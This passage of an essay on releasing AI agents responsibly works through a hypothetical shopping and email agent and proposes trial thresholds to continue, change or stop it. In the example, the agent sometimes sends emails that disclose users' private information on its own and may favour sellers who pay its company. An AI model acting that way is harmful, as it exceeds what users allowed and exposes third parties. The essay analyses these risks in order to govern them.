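Two years later, the agent almost never makes a mistake. A woman with severe arthritis no longer has to ask a neighbour to fill in her forms. The father's agent keeps track of his sister's birthday, chooses a present and writes the card, and her agent sends the thanks. The father and his sister haven't spoken since spring. A local bookshop has closed because agents tend to choose sellers whose websites are easy for software to use.

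The benefit may be large. If each wrong purchase takes an hour to correct, users lose 200,000 hours a month and save 150 times as many. That is a serious argument for releasing the agent, although the comparison leaves out the private disclosures and the sister.

Here the gadfly would ask which of the saved hours people would rather have spent doing the task themselves, and whether the sister would mind knowing who wrote her card. The agent also directs purchases worth $8 billion a month, so the gadfly would ask whom it serves if shops can pay to be chosen, and whether the company should want so much influence over what people buy, even if it never abuses that influence.

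To measure these effects, the company could give the agent to 50,000 people chosen at random from a waiting list of 100,000 and make the rest wait three months. It could then compare how much the two groups spent and how often they wrote their own messages to friends and family. An outside reviewer could check a sample of purchases to see whether the agent had favoured sellers who paid the company.

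#### Continuing, changing or stopping

Before the trial, the company agrees on thresholds for whether to continue, change or stop. "Continue" means admitting 500,000 users for another three months, and then everyone. "Change" means admitting nobody else until the company has fixed the problem. "Stop" means switching off the function that caused the problem. These numbers are also assumptions, and a real company would have to justify the ones it chose.

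| Measurement | Continue | Change | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong purchases per 10,000 | Under 5 | 5 to 20 | Over 20 |
| Private disclosures per million emails | Under 1 | 1 to 5 | Over 5 |
| Purchases from a paying seller when another offered the same item for less | Under 1% | 1% to 5% | Over 5% |
| Fall in personal messages that users write themselves | Under 5% | 5% to 20% | Over 20% |

At the assumed rates, the agent gets 10 purchases in 10,000 wrong, so the company has to change it, perhaps by requiring the user's approval for anything over $25. It also discloses private information 10 times per million emails, so the company has to stop it from sending email on its own. It could still write drafts for the user to check and send. With these changes, the company can keep much of the benefit with less risk.

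The threshold for personal messages is the hardest to defend, because nobody wants a wrong purchase but some users may be glad to write fewer birthday cards. Before switching anything off, the company should ask those users, and some of the people who receive their messages, whether they like the change.

The trial can't show what happens to the bookshop, or how two years of delegating to the agent affect a family. So the company would have to follow some users long after the full release and keep the ability to restrict the agent. If managers decide to continue despite a result in the "stop" column, they should publish their reasons or at least give them to the auditor.

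### Whether competition makes such rules too costly

Executives may agree with all of this and still say that they can't afford it. If 10 million people would each pay an assumed $20 a month, a six-month staged release could cost the company up to $1.2 billion in revenue. Refunding every wrong purchase would cost only $8 million a month. A rival could also release a less careful agent and attract the same customers, in which case the careful company would lose money without making the public any safer.

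Some evidence supports this objection. Jackson reports that after OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its work on models in August over safety concerns, days after Anthropic insisted that it didn't need to slow down because its own safety measures were good enough. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, which probably made delay more expensive.

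But OpenAI accepted these drawbacks for a while. It stopped training for two weeks in August and released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks after deciding against GPT-6.1 Astra. A leading company can evidently survive a delay of that length, but a smaller one might not, and OpenAI might not accept a delay of six months.

The rules also differ greatly in how much time and work they take. Managers can write down their reasons in an afternoon, so competition is a poor excuse for refusing to record why someone overruled an ethicist, though it is a good argument against long delays. A threshold adds little work or delay unless the product crosses it. The company in the example could launch an agent that drafts emails and asks before buying, then remove those limits as the evidence improved.

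The comparison with refunds also leaves out harm to other people. The company can refund a printer, but a refund can't make eleven colleagues forget the name of a clinic. Because the daughter isn't a customer, her loss may never appear in the company's accounts.

When a rule really is expensive to follow, the best response is to apply it to every competitor. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed independent monitoring of models during development, along with industry-wide and global regulation. Sunil reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported the proposal, while Mark Zuckerberg saw no need for a coordinated slowdown. Jackson argues that governments should decide whether the most capable models are safe enough to release, because companies have strong financial reasons to take risks. The European Union gained powers in 2026 to inspect models, restrict their sale and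 fine their developers.

Common rules could remove much of the disadvantage of being careful, but most proposals for such rules concern dangerous capabilities and loss of control. A company that delayed its agent because siblings might stop writing to each other would probably still bear that disadvantage alone.
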